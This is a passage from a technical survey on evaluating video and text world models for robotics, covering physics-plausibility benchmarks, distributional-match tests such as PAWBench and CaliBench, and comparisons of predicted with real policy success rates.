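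Whether a designer can avoid inversions by restricting the policies depends on the restriction. Keeping the policy close to the behaviour in the data leaves an open subset of policies, so inversions remain, but it can limit the resulting loss in performance. *Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a guarantee that the real improvement over the recorded behaviour is at least the estimated improvement minus two penalties, one for how far the new policy departs from that behaviour and one for errors in the learned value function. However, a policy restricted in this way can't improve much on the people or robots that produced the data.

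The theorem does not apply to a short list of fixed policies, and engineers can test each one on real hardware. But if an optimiser produces the list by searching inside the model, it may select those policies because of the model's errors. Qu and colleagues instead broaden the training data. They let weaker drivers crash in a conventional simulator and have an expert driving program label what each should have done, so that the world model has examples of many failures before a planner starts searching for them.

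## Benchmarks of physical plausibility

The bounds on model exploitation depend on the model's prediction error, which nobody can calculate for a video generator over every state and action. Researchers instead give generators test scenes and score the resulting videos. Most of these benchmarks test physical plausibility, so they score each predicted future by itself. Some use human or automated judges. Others measure the motion in a video, compare the video with footage of a real experiment, or check whether a model can distinguish possible events from impossible ones.

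### Human raters and model judges

People can rate plausibility directly, but their ratings are slow to collect, and every new model needs a fresh set. Many benchmarks therefore use a vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts images or video. For *WBench* (2026), a benchmark for interactive world models, three trained annotators rated each of about 6,000 generated videos from 1 to 5, and the developers fine-tuned an open Qwen model on the ratings. The fine-tuned model receives two frames from each second of a new video and a fixed request to rate the video's realism.

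A judge that sees two frames per second can miss anything that takes less than half a second. A mug that sinks into a table and pops out again within a third of a second may look fine in the frames before and after.

Judges are also less accurate about physics than about objects. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which GPT-5.5 correctly answered 88.4% of questions about the objects in videos but only 64.6% of those about the physics. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models on more than 3,300 video-text pairs that call for numerical answers. The models relied more on memorised knowledge than on the video and text they received. A judge that does the same might approve a video of a bouncing ball because balls bounce, and miss that this one bounces higher each time.

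*PVBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge model with direct measurement of the same physical properties. The measured scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human ratings, while the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.14. The judge gave its top mark 73.7% of the time, so it could hardly separate good videos from bad ones. Checking one judge against another may not reveal this problem, because the three judge models tested correlated with each other at 0.71 to 0.84. Reka's *PhysicalRealismBench* reports a similar result from another study, Physion-Eval, in which people could find a physical glitch in the vast majority of generated videos, while the best model critic detected only a fraction of them.

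### Measuring the motion

PVBench has 600 scenes, each with one version that starts from text and one that starts from an image. Specialised vision programs track the objects in a generated video and estimate quantities such as position, size and speed. The benchmark then checks these numbers against physical laws. Of its 25 physical properties, 17 depend on measurement alone, four on a judge model alone, and four on both. These are three of its seven scores for videos made from text, as of October 2026:

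| Model | Following the prompt | Motion and persistence of objects | Mechanics and conservation laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 92.2 | 55.6 | 30.0 |
| MiniMax H3 | 88.0 | 51.5 | 25.3 |
| Wan2.2 | 73.1 | 52.9 | 20.5 |
| LingBot-Video | 72.8 | 51.1 | 22.5 |
| Wan2.1 | 64.8 | 55.3 | 24.8 |
| SANA-Video 2.0 | 55.1 | 52.2 | 18.7 |

The models differ by 37 points in how well they follow a prompt but by less than five in how well objects move and persist. Starting from an image didn't reliably improve the physics. It raised MiniMax H3's score for following the prompt to 92.8 but lowered its mechanics score to 20.1.

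Chen and colleagues convert each measurement to a mark from 1 to 5, using thresholds they set by hand, and then rescale the marks to 100, so the scores are not percentages of correct videos. The results also depend on the settings of the vision programs. Raising the minimum confidence at which one program reports an object from 0.10 to 0.50 lowered the correlation with human ratings from 0.60 to 0.13.

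Gao and colleagues use controlled experiments in which unknown quantities cancel out. If someone throws a ball at an angle $\theta$ with speed $v$ under gravity $g$, its greatest height $H$ and its range $R$ satisfy

$$\frac{H}{R} = \frac{v^2 \sin^2\theta / 2g}{2 v^2 \sin\theta\cos\theta / g} = \frac{\tan\theta}{4},$$

which is 1/4 for a throw at 45 degrees. A program can measure both lengths in pixels without knowing the speed or the scale of the scene. Other tasks compare the periods of two equally long pendulums with different weights, or check that a rolling wheel turns as fast as it travels. There are 40 such tasks, in areas from optics to surface tension. Eight models each made four videos per task, and the best model scored 57.76 out of 100 in October 2026.

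A judge model first rates each video's consistency, $C$, from 0 to 100. If $C$ is at least 80 and the program has recorded a physics score, $P$, the total is $0.15C + 0.85P$. Otherwise, it is $0.15C$. The total still depends heavily on the judge's rating. A video with perfect physics and a consistency of 79 scores about 12, while one with a consistency of 80 and a physics score of 50 scores 54.5.

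Because gravity cancels out of the ratio, a throw filmed on the Moon would also pass the test. The free-fall task has the same limitation, since it checks only that distance grows with the square of time. A robot that learned to catch in a world with lunar gravity would close its hand too late on Earth. Gao and colleagues state that properties they don't measure remain unverified.

### Possible and impossible pairs

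Developmental psychologists study what infants know about objects by showing them a possible event and an impossible one and timing how long they look at each. Longer looking suggests surprise. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) explains that researchers adapt this method to video models by computing a surprise score for each frame from the model's output. A model that has learned the physics should have a higher score on the impossible video.

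*IntPhys 2* (2025) uses simulated scenes to test four principles: objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their properties, move along continuous paths, and don't pass through each other. Random guessing scores 50%. In 2025, most models scored about that in complex scenes, while people were nearly perfect. Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* tracks newer submissions to this and two related benchmarks.

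*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) warns that models can partly solve many physics benchmarks using superficial cues of appearance or motion. One way to reduce such shortcuts is to pair nearly identical videos for which the same question has opposite answers, and to give credit only if the model gets both right. Random guessing then succeeds 25% of the time instead of 50%.

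This method also works for models that never produce an image. But it tests recognition, which is easier than prediction. A model can pass by assigning a slightly lower probability to a ball vanishing than to it persisting, and still make balls vanish in one rollout out of five.

### Comparison with filmed experiments

*Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2026) introduced Physics-IQ, which compares generated videos with film of real experiments. The researchers performed each of 66 experiments twice and filmed them from three angles. Each video lasts eight seconds. The model receives the end of the first three seconds, or a longer part of them if it accepts video, and generates the remaining five.

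Three of the four measures compare where, when and how much things move. A program marks the pixels that change in the real video and in the generated one, then divides the number marked in both by the number marked in either. If the real and generated paths of a ball each cover 1,000 pixels and share 500, the overlap is 500/1,500, or 33%. The fourth measure is the average squared difference in pixel values between the two videos. The benchmark scales the results so that the second real take scores 100%. *GEOPHYS* (2026) describes 100% as the score at which a model's motion would be indistinguishable from a real repeat.

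The project page, *Physics IQ Benchmark*, lists 29.5% as the best score on an early leaderboard. In November 2026, Li and Wang measured scores from 29.1% to 39.6% for five open models at their normal settings, using only the central camera angle (*What One Sample Cannot See*). Wan2.2 scored highest.

A real recording is a more objective standard than a judge's opinion, but it includes incidental details. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano et al., 2026) audited the benchmark's 198 test videos and found unclear prompts in 69 and irrelevant movement in 59. One prompt described a tennis ball rolling towards a rubber duck but didn't indicate its speed. In another scene, where a duck just sits on a table, Wan2.2 added a hand that reached in and touched it, which lowers the score even though it breaks no physical law.

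Rädsch and colleagues rewrote the prompts, removed the irrelevant movement and changed how the scores add up. The new ranking of six models had a rank correlation of only 0.46 with the old one. Wan 2.2 fell from first to third, and P-Video from fourth to last. They also found that Sora 2 did notably worse in April 2026 than in October 2025, so a published score for a commercial model may not describe the version that customers use later.

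### Why one video says little

The deeper problem is that most experiments could have ended differently. Suppose a ball rolls onto a ridge and falls one metre to the left or one metre to the right, with equal probability. Call these positions −1 and +1. The benchmark has one recording, and it scores one generated video by the distance between the two final positions. A faithful model produces left and right equally often. A second model always shows a blurred ball in the middle, at 0, and a third always shows the ball on the left. Their average scores, where lower is better, are:

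| Model | Squared distance | Plain distance | Plain distance, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always in the middle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always left | 2 | 1 | 1 |

With squared distance, the blur wins, although no real ball ever stops in the middle. With plain distance, all three models tie. Li and Wang explain this with an identity from weather forecasting. Let $y$ be the recording, and let $X$ and $X'$ be two independent videos from the same model $Q$. For every distance $d$ that Physics-IQ uses,

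$$\mathbb{E}\,d(X,y) = \mathrm{KS}(Q,y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,d(X,X').$$

The first term on the right, called the kernel score, reflects how well the model's whole range of futures fits the recording. The second reflects only how much the model's videos differ from each other. A model can therefore improve its benchmark score by making its videos more alike, even if its predictions get worse. Li and Wang correct for this by generating two videos and subtracting half the distance between them, which gives the last column of the table. They use plain distance for pixels because the squared version, even when corrected, can't distinguish the faithful model from the blur.

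The effect shows up in real models. Video generators normally remove noise in dozens of steps, and cutting this to two produces blurry videos in which motion stops early. When Li and Wang made this cut, CogVideoX's official score improved from 0.301 to 0.356, but its corrected score fell from 0.737 to 0.607. The corrected scores of the other four models also fell.

Physics-IQ can also reward a video for staying still, because it counts two frames without motion as a perfect match. If something moves in the real frame with probability $p$, a frozen video scores $1-p$ on average. A moving video scores $pJ$, where $J$ is its average overlap with the real motion. If the best possible overlap is 0.3, the frozen video scores higher unless the probability of motion is at least 77%.

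The second real take is physically perfect and scores 1.000 on the official metric by definition. Li and Wang scored it as if a model had predicted that one future every time. It received 0.589, lower than any of the five generators at their normal settings, which scored between 0.698 and 0.766. Even real footage is a poor forecast if it is the only outcome predicted when several are possible.

### PAWBench

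PAWBench, by Pu and colleagues, tests distributional match directly by generating many videos from the same start. Each of its 50 scenarios fixes a picture and a single action, such as "flick the coin once". Half of the scenarios have known odds and involve tossing, spinning, routing a ball through branches, or drawing an item from a collection. The other 25 have only a list of possible outcomes and involve collisions, unstable objects, the reactions of people or animals, or changes in materials.

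Each of the eleven systems made 50 videos per scenario. Gemini 3.5 Flash classified the final result of each video according to written rules, or marked the result as unreadable. A scenario counted towards a system's average only if at least 20 of the 50 videos had a readable result. For scenarios with known odds, the score is the total variation distance from those odds, multiplied by 100, so lower is better. For the other scenarios, the score is the share of possible outcomes that appeared at least once.

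| Model | Distance from true odds | Scenes counted | Outcomes covered | Scenes counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 Super | 20.5 | 80% | 55.2% | 92% |
| MiniMax H3 | 24.2 | 68% | 48.7% | 92% |
| Wan2.7 | 26.3 | 92% | 50.0% | 96% |
| Wan2.2 | 26.3 | 64% | 63.4% | 92% |
| LTX-2.3 | 30.1 | 24% | 71.7% | 72% |
| LTX-2.5 | 30.2 | 60% | 57.4% | 88% |
| Seedance 2 | 30.5 | 100% | 50.9% | 84% |
| Kling 3 Std. | 34.9 | 92% | 52.8% | 88% |
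| Veo 3.1 Fast | 35.4 | 88% | 41.8% | 100% |
| LingBot-Video-MoE | 41.8 | 72% | 58.8% | 100% |
| HappyHorse | 43.1 | 92% | 47.1% | 100% |

The averages cover different scenes for different models, so close comparisons between them are unreliable. LTX-2.3 has the best coverage, but that average omits seven of its 25 scenes, and its average distance from the true odds is based on only six scenes.

Even a perfect model's 50 videos can't match the true odds exactly. Pu and colleagues simulated perfect models with the same numbers of readable videos and got an average distance of 8.3, with 99% of the simulated averages below 9.22. The real models averaged 31.2. When they retested four models with 100 videos instead of 50, the distances stayed about the same, although coverage rose for three of the four.

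Reading errors are harder to rule out. Seven people judged each of 1,500 videos, and on the 888 where both the panel and Gemini gave a clear answer, the two agreed 81.3% of the time. Agreement was 91.7% when six or seven people chose the same answer and 58.7% when only three or four did. Random misreadings would make a model that always shows the same result look better than it is. If a generator produced only heads and the reader got one video in five wrong, the count would be 80 heads to 20 tails, and the distance would drop from 50 to 30. Misreadings can also raise coverage, because a single misread video is enough for an outcome to count as covered.

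The score depends only on the end result, so a spinner that jumps unnaturally and then stops on blue counts as blue. Pu and colleagues recorded such faults in a separate audit and found that violations of the physical process were the most common.

*CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026), from the world-model developer Odyssey, reached similar conclusions with nine scenes, six models and 32 videos per scene. After correction for the number of tests, 28 of the 44 testable combinations of model and scene showed a statistically significant mismatch with the true odds. The other 16 may be wrong too, because a test with so few videos detects only large errors. Veo 3.1 showed the same face of a die in all 32 videos. No model produced more than three usable videos of a swinging double pendulum, mostly because the rods bent or broke.

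### Tilted pencils and printed signs

A faithful model's probabilities should change when the physics changes and stay the same otherwise. Pu and colleagues tested this with eight pairs of scenes. One pair shows an upright pencil, which should fall left half the time, and a pencil leaning left, which should always fall left. Wan2.2 made the upright pencil fall left in 16 of 49 readable videos (33%) and the leaning one in 27 of 46 (59%). The tilt made left falls more common, as it should, but not nearly enough.

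In other pairs, the change was irrelevant. A Galton board is an upright board on which a ball bounces down through rows of pegs into one of several bins. The researchers added a sign suggesting a particular result, which has no effect on the ball. Yet the sign changed the outcome in many of the videos from several systems. Irrelevant changes in appearance or text had similar effects in scenes with coins, dispensers and blind draws.

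If a robot's world model makes predictions that shift with a printed label, it might forecast a different grasp for the same mug in different packaging. This is a more serious fault than a constant bias in the predicted odds, which an engineer could correct.

### Attempts at a remedy

Pu and colleagues tried to fix the odds by changing the prompt, the random noise or the training.

In the first prompt experiment, GPT-5.5 was given the scene, but not the true odds. It predicted one possible outcome and wrote a prompt for it, repeating this for each of the 50 videos. The videos' distance from the true odds rose for all four generators tested, for example from 24.2 to 38.9 for MiniMax H3. GPT-5.5's choices were 44.3 from the true odds, further than the videos had been before. Language models are bad at drawing random samples, and the prompts carried this fault into the videos.

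The researchers then wrote the desired outcomes into the prompts in the correct proportions. Distances fell to between 10.8 and 18.0, and coverage rose to between 73.9% and 87.3%, but the generators produced the requested outcome only 37.6% to 58.1% of the time. The totals can still look right because misses partly cancel. If a generator shows tails when asked for heads about as often as the reverse, the overall split stays even. This method also requires someone to know the odds beforehand, which reduces the need for a model to predict them.

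The second remedy changes the random noise a generator starts from. The researchers drew the noise in groups of five, spacing the five starting points further apart than independent draws would be. Coverage rose for all three models tested, most for Cosmos 3 Super, from 55.2% to 63.9%. Average distance fell slightly for two models and from 30.1 to 19.9 for LTX-2.3, although few of that model's scenes counted in either condition. This helps a planner that looks at many rollouts find possibilities it would otherwise miss, but it doesn't change the odds for any single rollout.

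Only training changes those odds. Pu and colleagues fine-tuned five copies of Wan2.2 on pencil videos with different shares of left falls, and tested each copy on both pencils:

| Left falls in training | Upright pencil falls left | Leaning pencil falls left |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 3% |
| 20% | 32% | 50% |
| 50% | 74% | 81% |
| 80% | 98% | 100% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| *Correct answer* | *50%* | *100%* |

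None of the copies got both pencils right. More left falls in training made both pencils fall left more often, so the copies mostly learned a general bias toward one direction instead of how the result depends on the tilt. The experiment varied only how common each result was, so it doesn't show what a model would learn from a training set designed to teach the effect of tilt.

### Same picture, different physics

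Some of what determines an outcome isn't visible. In *Physically Viable World Models*, Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues (2026) built simulated scenes that look almost the same but have different physics. A ball rolls down a ramp into a tower of wooden or steel blocks, a soft jelly wall, or a cup of liquid. A robot arm pushes a wall with more or less friction under it, or pours a liquid as thin as water or as thick as honey.

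Thorpe and colleagues tested three kinds of model on these scenes. GPT-5.5 received still pictures of four scenes with varying amounts of explanation, and answered each prompt five times. With little explanation, it sometimes said that the ball would miss its target. With more, it usually named the right physical effects but often said only that the cup might tip and spill, although it did so in the simulation. The video generator LTX-2 continued two scenes from a first frame. Although its prompt described the ball knocking the cup over, the generated ball and cup moved wrongly on contact. V-JEPA 2 planned how a robot should push a wall in two settings, and they ran the plans in a physics simulator. The plans partly worked, but the model did not reliably adapt them when the wall was changed to concrete. These are examples without error rates, so they do not show how often the failures occur.

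The argument that goes with them is more general. Let $\theta$ stand for the hidden properties, such as the ball's material, and let $x$ be the picture, $a$ the action and $y$ the outcome. The best possible prediction from the picture is an average over everything that $\theta$ might be:

$$p(y \mid x, a) = \sum_\theta p(\theta \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, a, \theta).$$

Suppose half of all balls that look like this one are steel and half are painted wood, and only steel ones tip the cup. The best prediction from the picture is a 50% chance of tipping, however many similar pictures the model has trained on, even though any particular ball either tips the cup or doesn't. Thorpe and colleagues conclude that learning to predict observations is not enough for a robot. They want systems that choose the relevant physical variables for each question, estimate them, and run a suitable simulation.

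The argument proves that a picture can leave the answer open, but not that a predictor must handle this badly. If the picture doesn't settle whether a wall will tip, a model that gives tipping a 50% chance has made no mistake. In the jelly scenes, two walls slide instead of toppling because the table has low friction, which a person couldn't tell from the picture either. GPT-5.5's "might tip" may therefore sometimes have been the right answer.

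A physics simulator also needs to know what the ball is made of, and Thorpe and colleagues accept that their approach doesn't remove this limit. Their solution for an unknown liquid is to pour a little and estimate its viscosity from how it flows. A video model that receives the test pour as part of its history has the same evidence, but whether it would use it well is an empirical question. Thorpe and colleagues cite an older study that gives some reason to doubt it would. In that 2024 study of simulated mechanics, by Bingyi Kang and others, errors on unfamiliar cases depended more on how similar things looked than on the physical variables.

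Sadeghi and colleagues, who develop video models, point out that a single frame is too coarse to determine the path of a tumbling die. They argue that a model should therefore generate different futures in proportion to their probability. This is enough for many purposes, such as estimating how often a policy will succeed across a warehouse of mixed objects. But when a robot must decide what to do with one particular object and a mistake would have serious consequences, it has to test the object first.

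Developers have also begun to build physics into training. According to the survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), RoboScape learns to predict depth along with video, and ABot-PhysWorld trains a robot manipulation model specifically for physical behaviour. Better physics would help with LTX-2's contact failures, but it can't reveal what a painted ball is made of.

### Cartoons and other worlds

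A cartoon character who runs off a cliff hangs in the air before falling. If a user asks for a cartoon, a video in which the character drops at once is more physically plausible but a worse response. The permitted futures therefore depend on which world the user has asked for. Rädsch and colleagues add to every prompt that the video shows "a realistic scientific demonstration", which discourages stylised output. This is fair to the models, but the score then describes how they behave when asked for realism.

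Yu and colleagues choose the standard according to the model's purpose. They accept visual quality and plausibility as main targets for a system that generates video. For a system that supports decisions, they treat the same scores as diagnostics and place them at the lower levels of a scale from 0 to 7. Level 4 is often the first to test an action's effects, and levels 5 to 7 give the most direct evidence that a model helps with decisions.

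One generator may serve both purposes, so a robot developer needs to know that it won't switch to cartoon physics because a scene looks like a drawing. CaliBench includes a small test of this, with one photorealistic Galton board and one animated board. The correct odds are the same for both. Seedance 2.0's distance from those odds was 0.27 on the realistic board and 0.66 on the animated one. Runway Gen-4.5 scored 0.37 on the realistic board and did better on the animated one, at 0.20.

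## Comparisons of predicted and real policy success

A physically plausible video can show the wrong result for the action the robot took. To find out whether a world model can help choose between policies, researchers run the same policies in the model and on a real robot, or in a physics simulator they trust, and compare the success rates. This directly tests decision match, which requires the order of the policies in the model to be the same as their order in reality. It also tests whether the predicted success rates are correct, which decision match doesn't require.

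### Replays and closed-loop tests

In a replay, the policy attempts the task on the robot while researchers record its motor commands. The world model then generates a video from the first camera image and the recorded commands, and a judge decides whether the video shows success. In a closed-loop test, the policy runs inside the model, choosing each action based on the latest generated image.

Replays are easier for the model because the recorded commands can reveal the result. Suppose a robot misses a mug, and its policy reopens the gripper and reaches down again. Those commands make sense only if the first grasp failed. A replay also can't replace the robot trial, since the commands come from that trial. Closed-loop tests avoid both problems but let errors build up. If the model shows the mug in the gripper after a miss, the policy will continue as though it had the mug.

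The judge also makes mistakes. *GroundedDream* uses a trained classifier and tests it on 500 simulator videos with known results. The classifier labelled 24 of the 224 failures as successes and 8 of the 276 successes as failures. Even with a perfect world model, its labels would have given a success rate of 58.4%, when the true rate was 55.2%.

### Correlation and inflated success

Let $s_i$ be the real success rate of policy $i$ and $\hat s_i$ the predicted one. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs $(s_i, \hat s_i)$ follow a straight line. It is 1 if they lie exactly on a rising line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. Rank correlation is the same calculation applied to the ranks of the success rates, so only their order matters.

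Neither measure shows how much a ranking mistake would cost. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) does. For each policy, one finds all the others that the model ranks wrongly relative to it and takes the largest gap in real success among them. The MMRV is the average of these gaps over all $K$ policies:

$$\mathrm{MMRV} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \max_{j \neq i}\; |s_i - s_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{the model misorders } i \text{ and } j].$$

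All three measures can be perfect even when the predicted success rates are far too high. Suppose four policies really succeed 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of the time, and the model predicts 55%, 65%, 75% and 85%. The points lie on a straight line and the order is right, so both correlations are 1 and the MMRV is 0. But the predictions are 30 percentage points too high on average. A team that deploys any policy with a predicted success rate of at least 50% would accept all four, including the one that really succeeds only 10% of the time.

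Inflation also makes ranking harder in practice, because it narrows the gaps between the policies' predicted success rates. In this example, a real gap of 20 points appears as 10. If the team runs 50 rollouts per policy, the 30% and 50% policies will come out in the wrong order by chance about 14% of the time. With accurate predicted rates, this would happen only about 2% of the time.

### Four comparisons

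In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used replays to test their world model, HF-WM, on six general-purpose policies from RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real robot trials. They used the same 90 sessions for each policy, for a total of 540 real runs. GPT-5 judged the generated videos. The predicted success rates were off by 2.4 percentage points on average, and the model never reversed the order of two policies. Its MMRV of 0.002 comes from a single pair of policies that it predicted would tie, but whose real results differed by one success in 90 runs.

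*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) describes closed-loop tests of 18 policies. The policies were trained on human demonstrations that varied in number and quality, so that some would be much better than others. The tasks were moving toys into and out of a bowl, stacking blocks and folding a towel. Each policy had 20 real runs and 50 predicted ones.

In *Physical Canvas*, Xing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a world model that predicts touch as well as vision. They tested it in closed loop on a two-armed robot that placed test tubes, unscrewed bottle caps, moved blocks and turned a Rubik's Cube. The correlation between predicted and real success averaged 0.602 over the four tasks for the first version. They then added what they call state supervision. They trained a separate classifier on real recordings to recognise when a task was complete, and trained the world model further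 with a penalty whenever the classifier's output for a predicted image differed from its output for the real one. The average correlation rose to 0.885. Some measures of image quality improved and others got worse, so better images probably don't explain the gain.

In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used a simulator as the reference. They replayed 240 runs by four policies on three two-armed tasks, and people who didn't know which model had made each video judged the results. The runs formed 24 groups of ten, one for each combination of task, policy and visual setting. DreamTrue's predicted success rate for a group was off by 7.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12.9 for Ctrl-World, an earlier model from other researchers. DreamTrue showed 12 failures as successes and 11 successes as failures. These errors nearly cancelled out, which is partly why its overall predicted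 success rate was almost exactly right.

| Study | Reference | Test | Policies | Runs behind each reference success rate | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues (HF-WM) | Robot | Replay | 6 | 90 | 0.983 |
| Yin and colleagues (PlayWorld) | Robot | Closed loop | 18 | 20 | 0.877 |
| Xing and colleagues (Physical Canvas) | Robot | Closed loop | 3 | 20 | 0.885 (average of four tasks) |
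| Li and colleagues (DreamTrue) | Simulator | Replay | 4 | 10 | 0.964 |

These correlations don't show which model is best, because they also depend on the trials. If a policy succeeds half the time, 20 runs measure its success rate with a standard error of 11 percentage points. If the true success rates of PlayWorld's 18 policies were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, even a perfect model would typically reach a correlation of only about 0.93. HF-WM has an advantage because it replays the actions from the same runs that provide the real success rates. If a policy happened to choose a bad action in one of those runs, the replay includes it.

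The small number of policies also leaves a lot of uncertainty. By the usual formula, a correlation of 0.983 from six policies has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.84 to nearly 1, and PlayWorld's runs from about 0.69 to 0.95. Physical Canvas has nine data points per task, but they come from only three policies, each tested in three batches of trials. The test therefore mostly shows whether the model can tell three policies apart, which may sometimes be easy. On real robots, one of these policies never succeeded with the Rubik's Cube, while another succeeded about half the time. The correlation on that task was already close to its maximum before the researchers added state supervision.

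### Success after a failed grasp

The same error recurs across these studies. A gripper misses an object, but the generated video shows the object rising with the gripper. Yin and colleagues call this "hallucinated success" and found it to be the most common failure of the models they trained on human-collected data.

The error inflates the scores of weak policies most, because they fail most often. If a model shows every success correctly but turns half of all failures into successes, a policy with a 10% success rate gets a predicted rate of 55%, and one with a 70% success rate gets 85%. These are the inflated predictions in the example above, where both correlations were perfect. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, Ctrl-World showed a success in 26 of the 144 runs that had failed, yet its correlation with the simulator was 0.860.

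The suspected cause is the training data. Most robot recordings come from people demonstrating tasks, so when a gripper closes, the object nearly always rises. The recordings contain few examples of what happens after a miss. Tu and colleagues tested six earlier models on 100 successful and 100 failed runs, and the models predicted the failures less accurately on almost every measure. However, the successes came from a public dataset and the failures from separate robot trials, so the two sets may also differ in other ways.

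Yin and colleagues ran a better controlled test by training one model on six hours of human demonstrations and another on six hours of robot "play", in which a vision-language model proposed instructions and a robot policy attempted them, often clumsily. They then compared both models' predictions with real clips from more than 20 policies. The play-trained model's image error was 2% lower than the demonstration-trained model's on successful runs and 18% lower on missed grasps. The amount of data can't explain this difference, since it was the same for both models.

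Yin and colleagues also had people play freely with the same objects. The model trained on those recordings was the worst at evaluating policies, and its predictions were often blurry. They suggest that varied data can hurt if it doesn't resemble what policies do.

Both HF-WM and DreamTrue address the problem without collecting new failures. They alter recorded actions, for example by moving the point where the gripper ends up. The model then generates videos of the results, and training rewards those without visible physical faults. For DreamTrue, three people checked videos for 160 altered action sequences. With this training, the share showing a faulty interaction between robot and object fell from 48% to 6%. The robot arm in the videos already followed its commands closely before training, so a model can get the arm's movement right and still get the object's response wrong.

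This method is limited because no recording shows what the altered action would have caused. The reward can depend only on whether a result is possible, so a model can get the maximum reward while predicting the wrong probability of a slip.

### GroundedDream

*GroundedDream* instead compares generated videos with recordings of the same actions. The paper calls a world model aligned once it has gone through this training, so "aligned" here means something close to distributional match. The training works as follows:

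1. The researchers collect demonstrations and recordings of a policy's own attempts, including failures.
2. The world model receives the first image of a recording and the actions that followed, 16 at a time. It generates four consecutive chunks of video, 3.2 seconds in total, and starts each chunk from the last frame of the one before.
3. V-JEPA 2, an encoder that stays fixed, converts the recording and the generated video into features that reflect how the scene changes more than how it looks.
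4. A second network, called the critic, receives these features along with the starting image, the task and the actions. It gives each video a single score and learns to score recordings higher than generated videos.
5. The world model changes so that its videos get higher scores. Ordinary denoising training continues alongside this and preserves image quality.

The critic has to evaluate all four chunks together because the evidence may come late. When the gripper closes, its fingers can hide the mug from the camera, so only the lift shows whether the grasp worked.

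The researchers also penalise the critic if its score changes too steeply as the features change. With the slope limited to 1, the largest possible gap between the average scores equals the Wasserstein distance between recordings $P$ and generated videos $Q$:

$$W(P,Q) = \max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}[D(z)] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat z \sim Q}[D(\hat z)].$$

The Wasserstein-1 distance is the smallest average distance the generated features would have to move for their distribution to match that of the recordings. If the only feature were the mug's position, and every generated mug were three centimetres too far left, the distance would be three centimetres. Halving the error would halve the distance. Total variation ignores how far the features have to move, so it would not register the improvement.

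The first test measured how well the model distinguished action sequences that succeed from those that fail, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful sequence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5. On 500 simulator runs, alignment raised AUROC from 0.712 to 0.849, so the share of wrongly ordered pairs fell from 29% to 15%. Training on the policy's attempts and the model's own rollouts, without the critic, raised it to 0.791, which is more than half of the gain. The critic mattered more for predicting where objects were. The average position error was 9.0 pixels before alignment, 8.1 after training without the critic, and 5.5 with it. On longer tasks, with rollouts of 25.6 seconds, AUROC rose only from 0.593 to 0.665.

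AUROC here measures how well the model ranks action sequences, not policies, so the researchers also ran policies in closed loop, using versions saved at different points in training. The unaligned model overestimated success, especially for weaker versions. Alignment raised the correlation between predicted and simulator success from 0.817 to 0.959 for π0, a general-purpose robot policy, and from 0.534 to 0.914 for its successor, π0.5. The aligned model still overestimated success somewhat. One version of π0 succeeded in 42% of simulator trials, while the unaligned model predicted 58% and the aligned model predicted 50%.

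A harder test kept the policy the same and moved a bowl outside the range of positions in the training data. In one task, the policy's success rate in the simulator fell from 68% to zero. The unaligned model still predicted 36%, but the aligned model predicted 4%. This is good evidence that the aligned model responds to the scene instead of repeating a familiar success rate. However, the result comes from 25 runs per condition, and the contrast was much smaller in the only other task tested.

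Finally, the researchers used the world models to improve a policy for a real two-armed robot. The policy learned from ten demonstrations per task, then practised inside either the unaligned or the aligned model. The researchers ran each version of the policy 50 times on each of four tasks: standing up a bottle, grasping a pen, stacking cups and inserting a test tube.

| Policy | Real successes out of 200 | Success rate |
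|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 62 | 31% |
| Practice in the unaligned model | 78 | 39% |
| Practice in the aligned model | 102 | 51% |

Practice in the unaligned model provided eight points of the 20-point total gain, and alignment added the other 12, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.016). On one task, the researchers also checked for model exploitation by replaying actions from the model in the simulator. Over 50 rounds of practice, agreement between the outcomes in the model and in the simulator rose from 70 to 86 on a 100-point scale, so there was no sign that the policy was increasingly exploiting the model's errors.

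The robot trials show that the model is useful for training. The paper compares predicted and actual success rates only in the simulator, so it doesn't show whether the predictions are accurate for real robots.

### Behaviour consistency

Text-based world models raise a similar problem. Developers often score them by exact match, which checks whether the predicted text is identical to the real text. A misplaced comma and a missing "buy" button on a predicted shop page both count as errors, but only the missing button is likely to change what an agent does.

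Huang and colleagues instead use a behaviour consistency reward, which depends on how much the predicted page changes the probability that the reference agent gives to the next recorded action. Suppose the recorded action is to click "buy", and the reference agent gives it a probability of 60% on the real page. A predicted page with a misplaced comma might leave this at 60%, while one without the button might reduce it to 1%.

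Researchers tested the method on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and TextWorld, a set of text adventures. In several settings, most clearly in WebShop, the models' predictions stayed consistent with the real environment for longer. The quality of single-step predictions stayed the same or improved in three of four settings. The models also wrongly predicted success less often when used to evaluate agents, and agents that used the models to look ahead did slightly better.

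Both the reward and decision match depend heavily on the reference agent. If that agent ignores prices, a world model can get every price wrong without lowering either one, and a more careful agent that later relies on the same model will make bad purchases.

### The evaluation ladder

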